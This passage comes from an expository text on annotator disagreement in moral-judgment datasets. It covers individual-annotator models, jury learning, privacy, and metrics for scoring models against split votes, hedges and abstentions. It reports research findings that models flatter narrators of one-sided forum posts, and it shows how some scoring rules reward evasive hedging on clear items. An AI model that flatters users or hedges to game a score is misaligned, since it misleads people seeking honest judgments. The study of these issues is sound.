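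The researchers tried both on the tweets that 23 annotators had labeled for moral concerns, not for wrongdoing. The scores measure how well each model predicted individual annotators' labels on new tweets (macro F1, out of 100):

| Concern | No annotator information | One number per label | Separate weights | Gain from separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 16.6 |
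| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 5.2 |
| Average | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 10.2 |

The ten-point gain is large and hard to explain if the disagreement was mostly careless clicking, which can't be predicted from the text and the annotator's name. But it doesn't show that the model learned a separate moral outlook for each of the 23 annotators. When the team replaced the learned numbers in the simple version with a count of how often each annotator uses each label, the results were about as good. Much of the simple version's gain may therefore come from knowing which annotators mark moral concerns often and which do so rarely. The flexible version's further gain of six points is better evidence that annotators respond differently to particular kinds of content. However, groups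 of annotators worked on different topics, so some of this gain may come from using an annotator's identity to infer the topic.

Álvarez and Araque (2024), in *Moral Disagreement over Serious Matters*, used six topics from the same tweet collection and trained a separate BERT model for each annotator on each topic. The models' F1 scores ranged from 13, for an annotator who had labeled only 94 tweets on the topic, to 84. They then used the models' predictions to add a sentence after each tweet stating which moral values the different annotators had found, and trained another model to predict the majority label from the combined text. Its average score across the six topics was 84, compared with 54 for a model that saw only the tweet.

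That improvement is suspiciously large. On one topic, the three annotators' models each scored about 15, yet the model that combined their predictions scored 66. The researchers added predictions to every tweet, and if an annotator's model had been trained on a tweet, its "prediction" would mostly repeat the annotator's real label. The combined model could then find the majority label just by counting. Álvarez and Araque acknowledge that it is odd to use a merged label to test a method meant to preserve annotators' different perspectives.

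### Showing a language model examples

A chatbot's developer usually doesn't have thousands of votes from each user. The developer can instead put a few of a user's earlier verdicts into the prompt and ask the model how that user would judge a new case. For the wedding, the prompt might include the user's verdicts on a missed funeral, a canceled holiday and a parent who works weekends. This requires no training, and the user doesn't need to have helped build any dataset.

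The closest experiment on moral judgments steers models toward a profile of values instead of a real person. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the Moral Integrity Corpus, one of the datasets that borrow from Social Chemistry 101. It pairs moral questions from Reddit with chatbot replies, and three workers marked which of six moral values each reply supports or opposes. The researchers merged these marks into a score from 0 to 1 for each value. A target profile might be 1 on care and 0 on authority.

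Their method gives a language model five similar questions with scored replies, and the model then scores the new replies on each value. The program picks the reply whose scores are closest to the profile. Suppose the profile is 1 on care and 0 on authority. A reply that scores 0.9 on care and 0.6 on authority is √(0.1² + 0.6²), or 0.61, from the profile. A reply that scores 0.6 and 0.1 is √(0.4² + 0.1²), or 0.41, away, so the program picks this second reply, which shows less care but much less deference to authority.

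Across 60 profiles, this method picked the right reply 58.1% of the time with a small Llama model and 58.9% with one more than 20 times as large. Describing the profile in words gave 55.1% and 54.8%, respectively. Every question had at least two replies, so guessing would succeed about half the time at best, and all of these results are only slightly better than chance. The larger model did much better on a companion test about style and helpfulness (68.4%), which suggests that the moral scores, each based on three workers, are part of the problem.

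In one control experiment, Adams and colleagues showed the models five similar questions with the replies that fit the profile, much as a prompt might include a person's past answers. Accuracy didn't improve, going from 50.1% to 49.4% with Llama and from 54.1% to 53.7% with Mistral. These two models are very small by current standards, and a real person's choices may follow a clearer pattern than a random profile does. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a handful of verdicts conveys a moral outlook.

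People's inconsistency also limits how accurate any model can be. On the most evenly divided kidney choice in the experiment by Boerstler and colleagues, a person asked twice would answer differently about a fifth of the time. If people waver that much about the wedding, even a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would match a new vote only 89% of the time if everyone wavers a little, or 80% if some people waver a lot.

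### Choosing a jury

A site that removes offensive comments has to make one decision about each comment, even when annotators disagree. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the user of a system decide whose predicted ratings count. The user fills a jury, usually of 12, by describing each seat, for example "a Black woman" or "a conservative". The system predicts every annotator's rating of the comment, draws many juries that fit the description and averages the ratings within each one. The verdict is the median of those averages. The system also reports how the juries split, for example that 85% of them would call the comment toxic.

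The model learns a vector for the text, one for each annotator and one for each group an annotator belongs to. It learns each group's vector from the ratings of all its members, and the annotator's vector captures how that person differs from the group. This made it possible to model 17,280 annotators, most of whom had rated only 20 comments each. On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions of individual annotators' ratings were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on merged ratings. Its error was also lower when predicting the merged ratings (0.27 against 0.41).

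Eighteen moderators of online communities then composed juries with 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset's pool of annotators. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments, which shows that the choice of jurors matters but not that the new verdicts were better.

On the nursing-home item, a jury of six northerners and six southerners would on average vote 55% "wrong". Nine northerners and three southerners would average 72.5%, and three northerners and nine southerners 37.5%. On the wedding, where the communities don't differ, all three juries would average 55%. Choosing jurors by community therefore determines the expected verdict on the nursing-home item but has no effect on the expected verdict on the wedding.

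Gordon and colleagues say that choosing the jury is a normative decision, and they assign it to the person who deploys the model. Majority vote involves a similar decision, but whoever recruited the annotators made it, often without noticing. Making the decision visible is an improvement, but it also makes the decision easier to abuse. The program can find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. The team offers this feature as a way to understand the model, but a user could also use it to get the verdict they wanted. For moral scenarios, it is also often unclear who belongs on the jury. For the moderators, the people a comment insults were obvious candidates. For the wedding, the jury could include people whose siblings missed their weddings, or people who have been out of work for a year, but few datasets record either.

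### Why groups predict individuals poorly

Selecting jurors by age, gender or politics makes sense only if these characteristics are related to how people judge. Even a real relation can be useless for predicting individuals. Suppose 60% of northerners and 50% of southerners would condemn the narrator for missing the wedding. A survey of a few thousand people would easily detect the difference. But if the two groups are the same size, predicting a verdict of "wrong" for everybody would be correct 55% of the time, and knowing which group each person belongs to would not improve on that.

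Large surveys of annotators resemble this example. In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) had 4,309 people from 21 countries rate how offensive English comments were and fill out a questionnaire on moral values. In six of the eight world regions, people agreed significantly more with each other than with people from other regions. But agreement within regions was still low, at 0.09 to 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.09 to 0.11 across regions. The team deliberately chose many divisive comments, which lowers all of these figures.

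Davani and colleagues also sorted the annotators into six clusters by their moral values, and none of the clusters matched a region. The most cohesive cluster had an agreement of 0.18, higher than any region. The least cohesive had an agreement of 0.07, and its members agreed less with each other than with outsiders. People's stated values may therefore predict their judgments somewhat better than where they live, but only for some people.

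Researchers disagree about whether demographic information helps a model at all. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, describe an experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues (2023), who gave a model a separate layer for each age group, each gender and so on, using one characteristic at a time. This worked no better than leaving the information out or assigning people to groups at random. Zhang and Çöltekin argue that single characteristics are too crude. They combined education, politics, age, gender, race, sexuality and a few others, and predicted individual votes on two datasets, one of which Orlikowski's team had also used (F1, from 0 to 1):

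| Model | Hate speech | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, trained on majority labels | 0.415 | 0.486 |
| One output per annotator | 0.608 | 0.543 |
| Text and combined characteristics | 0.687 | 0.616 |
| The same, with vectors adjusted to annotators' agreement | 0.725 | 0.645 |

In the last row, training moves two annotators' vectors closer together when the annotators label the same text alike, and farther apart when they label it differently.

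These results are weaker evidence for group effects than they appear. Seven characteristics with several values each allow thousands of combinations, so the combination may almost uniquely identify many of the 2,316 hate-speech annotators. At most one annotator in the hate-speech test was missing from the training data. The model could therefore have learned the habits of particular people and recognized them by their characteristics. Ren and colleagues cite later work by Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) for the conclusion that such gains often come from annotator-specific behavior instead of shared demographic patterns. The table also lacks a text-only model trained on individual votes, which would show how much of the gain comes from not merging the labels.

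A better test would have the model predict the votes of annotators it has never seen. About a third of the annotators in the toxic-comment test were new to the model, but the scores above combine them with the familiar ones. Until researchers report results for new annotators separately, a builder has little reason to believe that a model told to judge as "a 40-year-old woman" would predict what a particular 40-year-old woman thinks about the wedding.

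### Few answers from each person

If groups are a poor substitute for individuals, the model needs data on individuals, and most datasets have little. The Gab annotators each judged thousands of posts, whereas crowdsourced workers often judge about 20 items. Zhang and Çöltekin blame this scarcity for the poor results of separate outputs in their experiment. In a moral dataset, useful data is even scarcer because nearly everyone gives the same answer on clear items. If a fifth of the scenarios are contested, only about four of an annotator's 20 answers help distinguish that annotator from others.

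Builders can recruit fewer annotators and collect more judgments from each, which improves the predictions but covers fewer people. They can also pool similar annotators. Mostafazadeh Davani and her coauthors suggested grouping people by how often they agree, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) does this, training one model per cluster instead of one per person. Its cluster models outperformed both majority-label training and individual models. Agreement is a more sensible basis for grouping than demographics because it directly reflects the judgments being predicted. But builders still have to merge the votes within each cluster, and the merged labels omit the views of anyone who disagrees with the rest of the cluster, as they would on an ordinary panel.

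### Privacy

A model that predicts a person's votes well is also a record of that person's opinions. An annotator who agreed to judge 40 scenarios has not obviously agreed to let strangers ask a model what they think about adultery or abortion. Removing names offers limited protection, because a combination of age, race, politics, sexuality and education may identify someone to an acquaintance or employer. The jury-learning interface displays each juror's background next to all their annotations. A wrong prediction can also do harm by attributing to a real person a view they don't hold.

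Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues consider small pools of annotators especially risky for privacy and recommend releasing individual labels only in anonymized form and with appropriate consent. But the methods predict best with many answers from each person and detailed information about them, which also makes people easiest to identify. A builder can reduce the risk by publishing the votes with random IDs and leaving out the demographics. This data is enough for separate outputs, annotator vectors and clusters, but not for a jury selected by gender or politics, which requires the demographics.

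### Merging the votes later

Many uses still require one decision. A site removes a comment or leaves it up, and a test of moral judgment needs a reference answer. If a model predicts individual annotators, its builder can choose the aggregation rule after training instead of before, and can apply a majority vote, a four-fifths threshold or a chosen jury to the same predictions without collecting new votes. The builder can also count the predicted votes to produce a soft label.

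The delay also helps keep connected labels consistent. An agreement threshold can ensure this consistency only if the same people judge all the labels. With predicted votes, the same 18 or 23 annotators can judge the duty, the excuse and the verdict in the wedding scenario. This works only if each annotator's predicted votes are consistent with each other, which these methods don't guarantee.

But the quality of a predicted vote depends on the data behind it. Ren and colleagues' flexible model did worse on merged labels, probably because they averaged its predictions for all 23 annotators. Many of the annotators had never seen a tweet on the topic in question, so the average included guesses about how they would have read it. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they have no good way to combine the individual predictions into a merged label.

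Mostafazadeh Davani and her coauthors warn that fixing this by giving more weight to the outputs that best predict the majority, or by dropping the rest, could marginalize minority views even more than an ordinary majority vote does. The outputs that least match the majority often include those of people who consistently disagree with it, and a separate output for each annotator makes these people easy to find.

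## Scoring models when the reference answer is contested

However developers train a model, they usually report its accuracy against the stored labels. Suppose a test has 60 items like the jar and 40 like the wedding, and panels of five annotators label them all by majority vote. Three models take the test. Each of them always gives the same answer to the same item:

| Model | 60 clear items | 40 contested items | Expected accuracy |
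|---|---|---|---|
| Majority model | Condemns every act | Sides with the 55% | 84% |
| Minority model | Condemns every act | Sides with the 45% | 76% |
| Lenient model | Excuses 8 thefts and condemns the rest | Sides with the 55% | 76% |

The panels label almost every clear item "wrong", but they side with the 55% majority on only 59% of the contested items. The majority model's expected score is therefore 60 + 0.593 × 40, or about 84%, and the minority model's is 60 + 0.407 × 40, or about 76%. No model can expect more than 84% without knowing how these particular panels voted, so a model that scored 95% would probably have seen the labels. BEST estimates this kind of ceiling from real votes.

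The majority model scores eight points higher than the minority model because it gives the more popular answer on contested items. This reflects better moral judgment only if the 55% are right about siblings and job interviews. The two models don't differ in basic competence, because they give identical answers on the clear items. The lenient model lacks basic competence, yet it gets the same 76% as the minority model. Reporting clear and contested items separately lets a researcher distinguish these two models, since the lenient model gets only 87% on the clear ones.

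The size of the gap also depends on how many annotators label each item. With 101 annotators per item, the same majority model would score 94% and the same minority model 66%. With five, the minority model would come out ahead by chance on about 9% of answer keys and tie on another 6%.

A person picked at random would score about 77% on this test. The majority model scores seven points higher only because it always gives the majority answer, so its lead does not show superhuman moral judgment.

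### Measuring distance from the vote shares

Researchers can compare a model with the vote shares instead of a single label. They first need the model's own shares, which they get from its output probabilities or by asking the same question many times. The simplest measure is the *total variation distance*:

TV(p, q) = ½ × Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

where pₖ is the share of people who give answer k and qₖ is the share of the model's answers that are k. With two possible answers, this is just the difference between the two shares for "wrong". It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

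Suppose one model answers "wrong" about the wedding in 99 of 100 runs, and another does so in 60 of 100. If researchers count each model's most common answer, both have the same accuracy:

| | "Wrong" in 99% of runs | "Wrong" in 60% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Point for accuracy if the label is "wrong" | 1 | 1 |
| Total variation distance | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Cross-entropy against the soft label | 2.08 | 0.69 |
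| Chance that one answer contradicts a random person | 45% | 49% |

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is awkward as a test score. If a model answers "wrong" in all of 20 runs, its estimated probability of "not wrong" is zero, and a single dissenting annotator makes the cross-entropy infinite. Scores are also hard to compare between items, since a perfect match on the wedding (0.69) looks worse than a prediction of 75% on the jar when the annotators' share is 95% (0.34).

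Total variation distance avoids both problems, but with small panels it favors models that overstate the consensus. On the jar, a model that correctly puts the share at 95% is off by 0.08 on average from the votes of five annotators. A model that puts it at 100% is off by only 0.05, because most such panels are unanimous. Cross-entropy doesn't have this flaw, since its expected value is lowest at the population's true share for a panel of any size.

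The last row of the table is a form of *per-annotator error*, which compares the model with individual people. If annotator j's vote is tⱼ and the model's prediction of that vote is yⱼ, both coded 0 or 1, the error on an item with a annotators is

(1/a) × Σⱼ |tⱼ − yⱼ|

This measure is the share of annotators whose votes the model got wrong. A model that predicts each annotator separately can bring it close to zero even on a contested item, but one that gives everybody the same verdict can't get below 45% on the wedding item.

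Two more models show how far the measures can diverge on the 100-item test. One of them draws every answer at random in proportion to public opinion, and the other tosses a fair coin:

| Model | Accuracy | Total variation distance | Contradicts a random person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 84% | 0.21 | 21% |
| Minority | 76% | 0.25 | 25% |
| Lenient | 76% | 0.28 | 28% |
| Proportional | 77% | 0 | 25.5% |
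| Coin | 50% | 0.29 | 50% |

The proportional model has a perfect distance score, yet its answers differ from people's answers more often than the majority model's do. The coin model has the worst distance overall, but on contested items alone its distance would be only 0.05, compared with 0.45 for the majority model, so it would score very well on a test made up entirely of such items.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* compared models' and people's choices in ambiguous dilemmas. GPT-4o mini agreed with people most often, at a rate of 0.65, but high agreement didn't guarantee a close match with the share of people choosing each option. Some small, old models, such as Llama 2 7B, had low cross-entropy with those shares because they answered almost at random. The paper attributes their indecision to noise rather than to the difficulty of the dilemmas.

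### Disagreement deconvolution

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to build disagreement into ordinary test scores. The researchers wanted to know what share of people would agree with each of a model's decisions. To ignore slips and wavering, they compared the model with each annotator's *primary label*, the answer that person would give most often if asked repeatedly.

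The method starts with annotators who judged the same item twice. If they contradict themselves at rate r, the probability f that any one answer differs from the person's primary label is

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

The next step removes these flips from the vote shares. With two possible answers, an observed share p becomes

p* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

and the method replaces any negative result with zero. It then draws at least ten labels per item from the corrected shares and computes accuracy or any other score against all of them.

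In the kidney experiment by Boerstler and colleagues, r was about 0.2 on the most evenly divided pair, which is a plausible value for the wedding. Then f is 0.113, and the share answering "wrong" goes from 55% to (0.55 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.225), or 56%. Correcting for a fair amount of wavering hardly changes the split, because people waver in both directions. If f is 0.01 for the jar, its share rises from 95% to 96%. On the 100-item test, the majority model would agree with about 80% of primary labels, compared with 79% of raw votes.

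Gordon and colleagues applied the method to an imaginary model that reproduces every majority label, which would get a perfect score on an ordinary test. Its adjusted accuracy was 99.7% for deciding which sense of a word a writer meant, 91.1% for naming the object in a picture, 79.5% for rating adult content, and 62.6% for judging whether articles were credible. For toxic comments they used ROC AUC, which is 1 for perfect sorting and 0.5 for guessing, and the imaginary model got 0.73. The adjustment lowered a real toxicity model's score from 0.97 to 0.73. The real model was therefore about as good as a model that gives one verdict per comment can be, but people would still often disagree with it.

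The correction is rough. The team checked it on comments that the same annotator had labeled at least three times, which showed the person's usual answer. The method moved the accuracy estimate only 27% of the way from the uncorrected figure to the one based on usual answers. It also counts a torn annotator's less frequent answer as wrong, although the annotator might accept either verdict. Its lasting contribution is the question of how many people would agree with a decision, which researchers can ask about any dataset that keeps the votes.

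### The 2025 competition

In the 2025 competition that Leonardelli and colleagues organized, fifteen teams submitted predictions. One task was to predict the share of annotators who gave each answer, and the other was to predict individual annotators' votes. Accuracy against a majority label didn't count. The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and inference rather than morality, but the competition is still a useful test of the scoring measures.

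The organizers dropped the cross-entropy used in earlier rounds, citing a finding by Rizzi and colleagues (2024) that it behaves counterintuitively. For irony and inference, they used the *Manhattan distance*, which is twice the total variation distance. For the two datasets with rating scales, they used the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. If everyone rates a reply 2 out of 6 for sarcasm, the Wasserstein distance is 1 for a prediction of 3 and 4 for a prediction of 6, while the total variation distance is 1 for both. For individual votes, they used either per-annotator error or the average distance along the scale.

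The baseline always predicts the most common answer or the most common set of shares. Lower scores are better, and scores are comparable only with the baseline beside them:

| Dataset | Shares: best team | Shares: baseline | Votes: best team | Votes: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Paraphrases | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
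| Inference | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

The irony dataset resembles most moral datasets, with a yes-or-no question, 506 annotators and about five votes per item. The best team's predicted vote shares were off by about 21 percentage points on average, and it got 29% of individual votes wrong, only slightly fewer than the baseline. Part of the error in vote shares is unavoidable with so few votes per item. Even a team that knew the population's split on the wedding would miss the split in a panel of five by 18 points on average.

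The large improvements came on the paraphrase and inference datasets, where the same four people had labeled all 500 items. The leading teams there also gave their models the annotators' written explanations, which may have made the votes much easier to predict. In all four datasets, every annotator in the test set also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the models would predict a new annotator's votes.

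All three top teams predicted each annotator's vote and then counted the votes to get the shares. The overall winner found that examples of an annotator's earlier answers helped a lot, while demographic information hardly helped. This fits the doubts about using group membership in place of individual data.

### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

Russo and colleagues used total variation distance to compare models' moral verdicts with people's on the Moral Dilemma Dataset, their collection of rewritten forum posts. Over all 1,618 dilemmas, the GPT models averaged 0.23 to 0.25, the Claude models 0.29 to 0.33, and a panel of different models 0.22. The GPT models' distance was small when people largely agreed but about 0.34 when people were almost evenly split.

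On average, the GPT models did no better than a model that always gave the majority's verdict, or one that answered "acceptable" exactly half the time on every dilemma. Either strategy would be off by about 0.25 on average, because the researchers divided the dilemmas into five bands of consensus, from 50–60% up to 90–100%, with almost exactly the same number in each. The results by band are more informative than the average because they show that the GPT models' errors were largest on the divided dilemmas, where the errors from answering "acceptable" half the time would be smallest.

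The results also depend on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. The averages above are for a temperature of 1. At 0, where a model nearly always repeats its most probable answer, the distance rose from 0.25 to 0.34 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.29 to 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model that always gave the majority's answer would have a distance of 0.25, so both models must have given the minority's answer fairly often.

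Even the close match at high consensus depends on how the team prepared the dilemmas. On the original forum posts, models matched people well when over 90% supported the narrator (a KL divergence of 0.12) but much worse when over 90% blamed the narrator (above 0.35). The researchers attribute this to flattery. After they rewrote the posts as neutral dilemmas, the figures were 0.12 and 0.14. People who ask a chatbot for advice usually tell the story from their own side, so the original posts may be the more realistic test.

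It is still unclear whether most of the verdicts in the paper favored the narrator. Russo and colleagues' 2025 preprint reports that 63% did and 27% went against, but the version published in March 2026 reverses these figures. Either way, the shares add up to 90%, although the dataset keeps only two verdicts. The shares don't affect the distances, but they do affect how to interpret them. If the preprint is right, a model that answered "acceptable" to everything without reading the dilemmas would be off by roughly a third on average, only slightly worse than the GPT models. If the published version is right, it would be off by roughly two-thirds.

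The team's method of prompting models with varied human values reduced the average distance from 22 to 8 percentage points, and from 24 to 11 on 300 dilemmas that the team hadn't used to develop the method. For the most divided dilemmas, the team reports a distance of only 5 points. With about 32 answers per dilemma, even a model whose underlying rate equaled the recorded human share would typically miss that share by about 7 points, so the 5-point result is hard to trust.

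### Tests of newer models

Newer models don't seem to vary their answers any more than the ones Russo and colleagues tested. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, gave 25 models 2,262 requests for advice, each with two possible courses of action. The scenarios test traits such as empathy and assertiveness, so they concern how to behave toward others more than who did wrong. Ten people chose the better action in each scenario, and each model answered 20 times in its own words.

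When people split evenly, a model gave the same recommendation in over 91% of its answers on average, compared with about 59% for the more common side in twenty coin tosses. Many models differed from the human split by close to 50 percentage points, the most possible when people are evenly divided. Asking a different company's model wouldn't have helped much either, because among single answers from ten models of different families, at least 83% agreed on average, compared with about 62% for ten coin tosses.

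This is partly because the researchers told the models to commit to one action, to learn what they would recommend to a user who insists on a clear answer. The test therefore shows that models tend to choose the same action when they have to choose one, but not how they would present a question that divides people without that instruction.

Even some of the most capable models also recommended the unpopular action in 15% to 20% of the scenarios where people largely agreed. This is more serious than a large distance from human judgments on an evenly split scenario, because it can't be a side effect of giving consistent answers. The researchers suggest that models share certain biases, such as encouraging people to express emotions when most annotators preferred composure.

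Larger models can be further from human judgments than smaller ones on divided questions. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested models on 300 TikTok posts and scored questions with high and low human agreement separately. For the contested question of whether a post was intolerant, they used the *Brier score*, here the squared difference between the model's and the annotators' shares of "intolerant" answers. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 0.17, much better than the 27-billion-parameter version's 0.31, although the two were about equal on the questions with high agreement. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that the more capable models from each major company differed more from US adults in the moral concerns they relied on, though it used only one human sample.

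### The same verdict for different reasons

On items with high agreement, models now match people's labels about as well as people match each other's. When Machidon and colleagues had 500 ETHICS items relabeled, pairs of annotators agreed 88.1% of the time. Of three leading models at the time, ChatGPT 5.2 matched the new majority labels on 88.3% of items, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 88.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 88.9%.

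The human figure compares two individuals, while the others compare a model with a majority of three, so they don't measure quite the same thing. Pairwise agreement of 88.1% means that about 18% of the items split two to one. An average annotator therefore matched the majority label 94% of the time, partly because their own vote counted toward it. If the models matched the majority on 50% to 70% of the split items, they agreed with an individual annotator 86% to 89% of the time, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other.

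The published kappas, 0.849 to 0.857 for the models and 0.755 for the annotators, could easily mislead readers into thinking the models did much better. Working backward from these numbers gives a chance agreement of about 22% for the models and 51% for the annotators. The researchers probably pooled the labels from all five parts of ETHICS when they scored the models, which makes chance agreement look lower than it is when every item has two possible answers.

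The annotators and models also gave reasons for their labels in three parts of the test. In the part about duties, one excuse came from a driver who was supposed to pay cash at a toll booth: "No because I stole this car." Every annotator and model rejected it, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. Across this part, the annotators' most common reason was "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the leading models' most common reason was "morally wrong" (57.0%).

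In the everyday part, annotators and models could choose several moral principles for each act they considered wrong. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number either chose. Average overlap was 0.69 between two leading models, 0.42 between two annotators and 0.35 between an annotator and a model. Models chose respect more often than people did, but chose truthfulness and keeping promises less often.

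Machidon and colleagues conclude that a model can agree with people's labels without sharing their moral grounds. Their results support this, but the annotators differed from each other nearly as much as they differed from the models. The similarity among the models' own reasons is more striking. The human sample was only five people with a broadly Central European background. A model's stated reason also isn't necessarily what produced its answer.

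If a model and people reach the same judgment for different reasons, they may disagree when the facts change. Suppose the narrator had promised to be the best man. People who think about promises would judge the missed wedding more harshly, while the judgment of a model that relies mainly on respect might barely change. A test that records only labels could detect this only if it included both versions of the story.

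### Predicting opinion and making a decision

Closely matching the vote shares is clearly good when the task is to predict what people think. It is less clear that a model should give its own verdicts in the same proportions. If 55% of voters thought someone had done wrong, such a model would tell 55 of 100 people with that same story that they had done wrong and the other 45 that they hadn't, purely by chance. If a fifth of the population held a prejudiced view, the model would express that view in a fifth of its answers.

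Gordon and colleagues object that a website must either remove a comment or keep it, so even a model that predicts the shares perfectly may make decisions that many people reject. For a single decision, the majority's answer pleases the most people, and varying it at random only adds disagreement. Kang and Mussmann likewise distinguish *calibration*, or how well a model's probabilities match the votes, from the quality of its decisions. They propose an error rate that weights each item by the margin of its vote, using the same weights they tried in training. A model that makes most of its mistakes on close votes then gets a better score. On toxic comments, a simple model's error fell from 5.3% to 1.8% with this weighting.

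The same weights distinguish the minority model from the lenient one, which had equal accuracy on the 100-item test:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy weighted by vote margin |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 84% | 93% |
| Minority | 76% | 87% |
| Lenient | 76% | 82% |

This is a sensible way to score a model's decisions if close votes mean either answer is acceptable. But a close vote can also mean two groups firmly hold opposite views, in which case a wrong decision may matter a great deal to half the population.

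There is also a case against always giving the majority's answer. Taubenfeld and colleagues use how closely a model matches the split in human answers as a diagnostic, not a target, and they leave open how a model should respond when people disagree. But they point out that one model may advise millions of people. A chatbot whose advice always favors family could push a whole population in that direction, while a friend with the same view influences only a few decisions. This combined effect can be a concern even if each answer is reasonable.

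Researchers can avoid some of this conflict by asking the model two separate questions. They can ask what share of people would call the act wrong and score the estimate against the votes, then ask for the model's own verdict and judge it as a decision. Sampling verdicts mixes the two questions, because a model may correctly estimate that opinion is split 55 to 45 and still answer "wrong" every time.

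A single reply can also include more than one view. Russo and colleagues tried this by combining several of their value-based answers into one. They showed 100 people both kinds of reply for five dilemmas each. Participants rated the combined replies as reflecting more perspectives (4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale) but preferred them only 51.6% of the time, which could easily be chance with 500 comparisons.

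## Scoring hedged, abstaining and "it depends" answers

A reply that presents both sides of the wedding and stops there can't match an answer key that contains only "wrong" and "not wrong". A *hedged answer* gives considerations on both sides without a firm verdict. A *conditional answer* gives different verdicts for different facts, and an *abstention* is a refusal or a choice not to give a verdict. Under a binary key they all fail in the same way, although they make quite different claims:

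| Reply about the wedding | What it claims | What would make it a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| "People disagree about this" | Opinion is divided | A large panel splits on the item |
| "I'm unsure" | The model can't tell which verdict is right | When the model has to answer such items anyway, it does much worse than on items it is sure about |
| "It depends on whether the interview could be moved" | A fact missing from the story decides the verdict | People's verdicts change when the story states that fact |
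| "I can't judge this for you" | Nothing about the case | A verdict would do harm, or the decision belongs to somebody else |

"People disagree" is a correct answer for the wedding scenario, where opinion splits 55 to 45, but not for the charity jar. A model that knows about this split knows what people think, though it may still be unsure who is right. Votes can support or refute only claims that people disagree or that facts are missing. They can't show whether a refusal was appropriate, because that depends on who is asking and why, which a dataset of short scenarios rarely records.

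### Count as wrong, drop, or force a choice

Three hypothetical models are scored on the test with 60 items like the jar and 40 like the wedding, each item labeled by five annotators. The majority model answers every item. The careful model judges every theft wrong and hedges on every wedding. The evasive model judges ten thefts wrong and hedges on the other 90 items. If forced to choose, the careful and evasive models would give the same answers as the majority model.

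| Treatment of a hedged answer | Majority model | Careful model | Evasive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as wrong | 84% | 60% | 10% |
| Drop the item | 84% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Force a choice | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Give half a point | 84% | 80% | 55% |

Counting hedges as wrong lowers the careful model's score by 24 points because it did not guess how 40 small panels had voted. Dropping the hedged items gives the evasive model a perfect score. A researcher who drops them should also report *coverage*, the share of items on which the model gave a verdict, which is 60% for the careful model and 10% for the evasive one.

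Forcing a choice shows which way a model leans, but not whether it would have hedged with a real user. Giving hedged answers half a point ranks the careful and evasive models most sensibly, but it also has problems.

### When answering is worth the risk

A researcher can also charge for mistakes. Suppose a model gets 1 point for matching the label, loses L points for a mismatch and gets 0 for abstaining. If its chance of a match is q, its expected score for answering is

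q − L(1 − q)

This is above zero only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). A model that knows how the population divides has a 99.9% chance of matching a five-person panel on the jar and a 59.3% chance on the wedding:

| Penalty L | Answer only if q is above | Expected score on the jar | Expected score on the wedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 67% | 1.00 | −0.22 |
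| 4 | 80% | 0.99 | −1.03 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.99 | −3.07 |

With any penalty between about 1.5 and 860, the model scores highest by condemning the theft and abstaining on the wedding. Most researchers would want this behavior, and the scoring rule produces it without anyone marking which items are contested.

But q is the chance of matching the label, not the share of people who agree with the verdict. If 101 annotators judge the wedding, their majority is "wrong" 84% of the time, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining for any penalty up to about 5. The rule now favors a flat verdict even though public opinion is as divided as before. A researcher can avoid this by scoring each answer against one randomly chosen annotator. The chance of a match is then 95% on the jar and 55% on the wedding for a panel of any size, and answering has the higher expected score only when the penalty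 is below 19 for the jar and about 1.2 for the wedding.

The rule works only if the model is told the penalty and can estimate its own chance of a match. Choosing L also requires judging how much worse a bad verdict is than no verdict, which probably differs between a quarrel over a wedding and a decision about medical care.

### Why fixed credit rewards hedging

Suppose a hedged answer scores half a point, a match scores one and a mismatch loses one. Hedging then has a higher expected score than answering whenever the chance of a match is below 75%. A model that hedges on all 100 items gets 50 points without having judged anything. The lenient model, which excuses 8 of the 60 thefts and otherwise sides with most people, gets 51. Any model that answers everything and matches fewer than 75 labels would score higher by hedging on every item, including the thefts. On a test made up only of weddings,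 even the majority model would average 0.19 points per item, compared with 0.5 for hedging.

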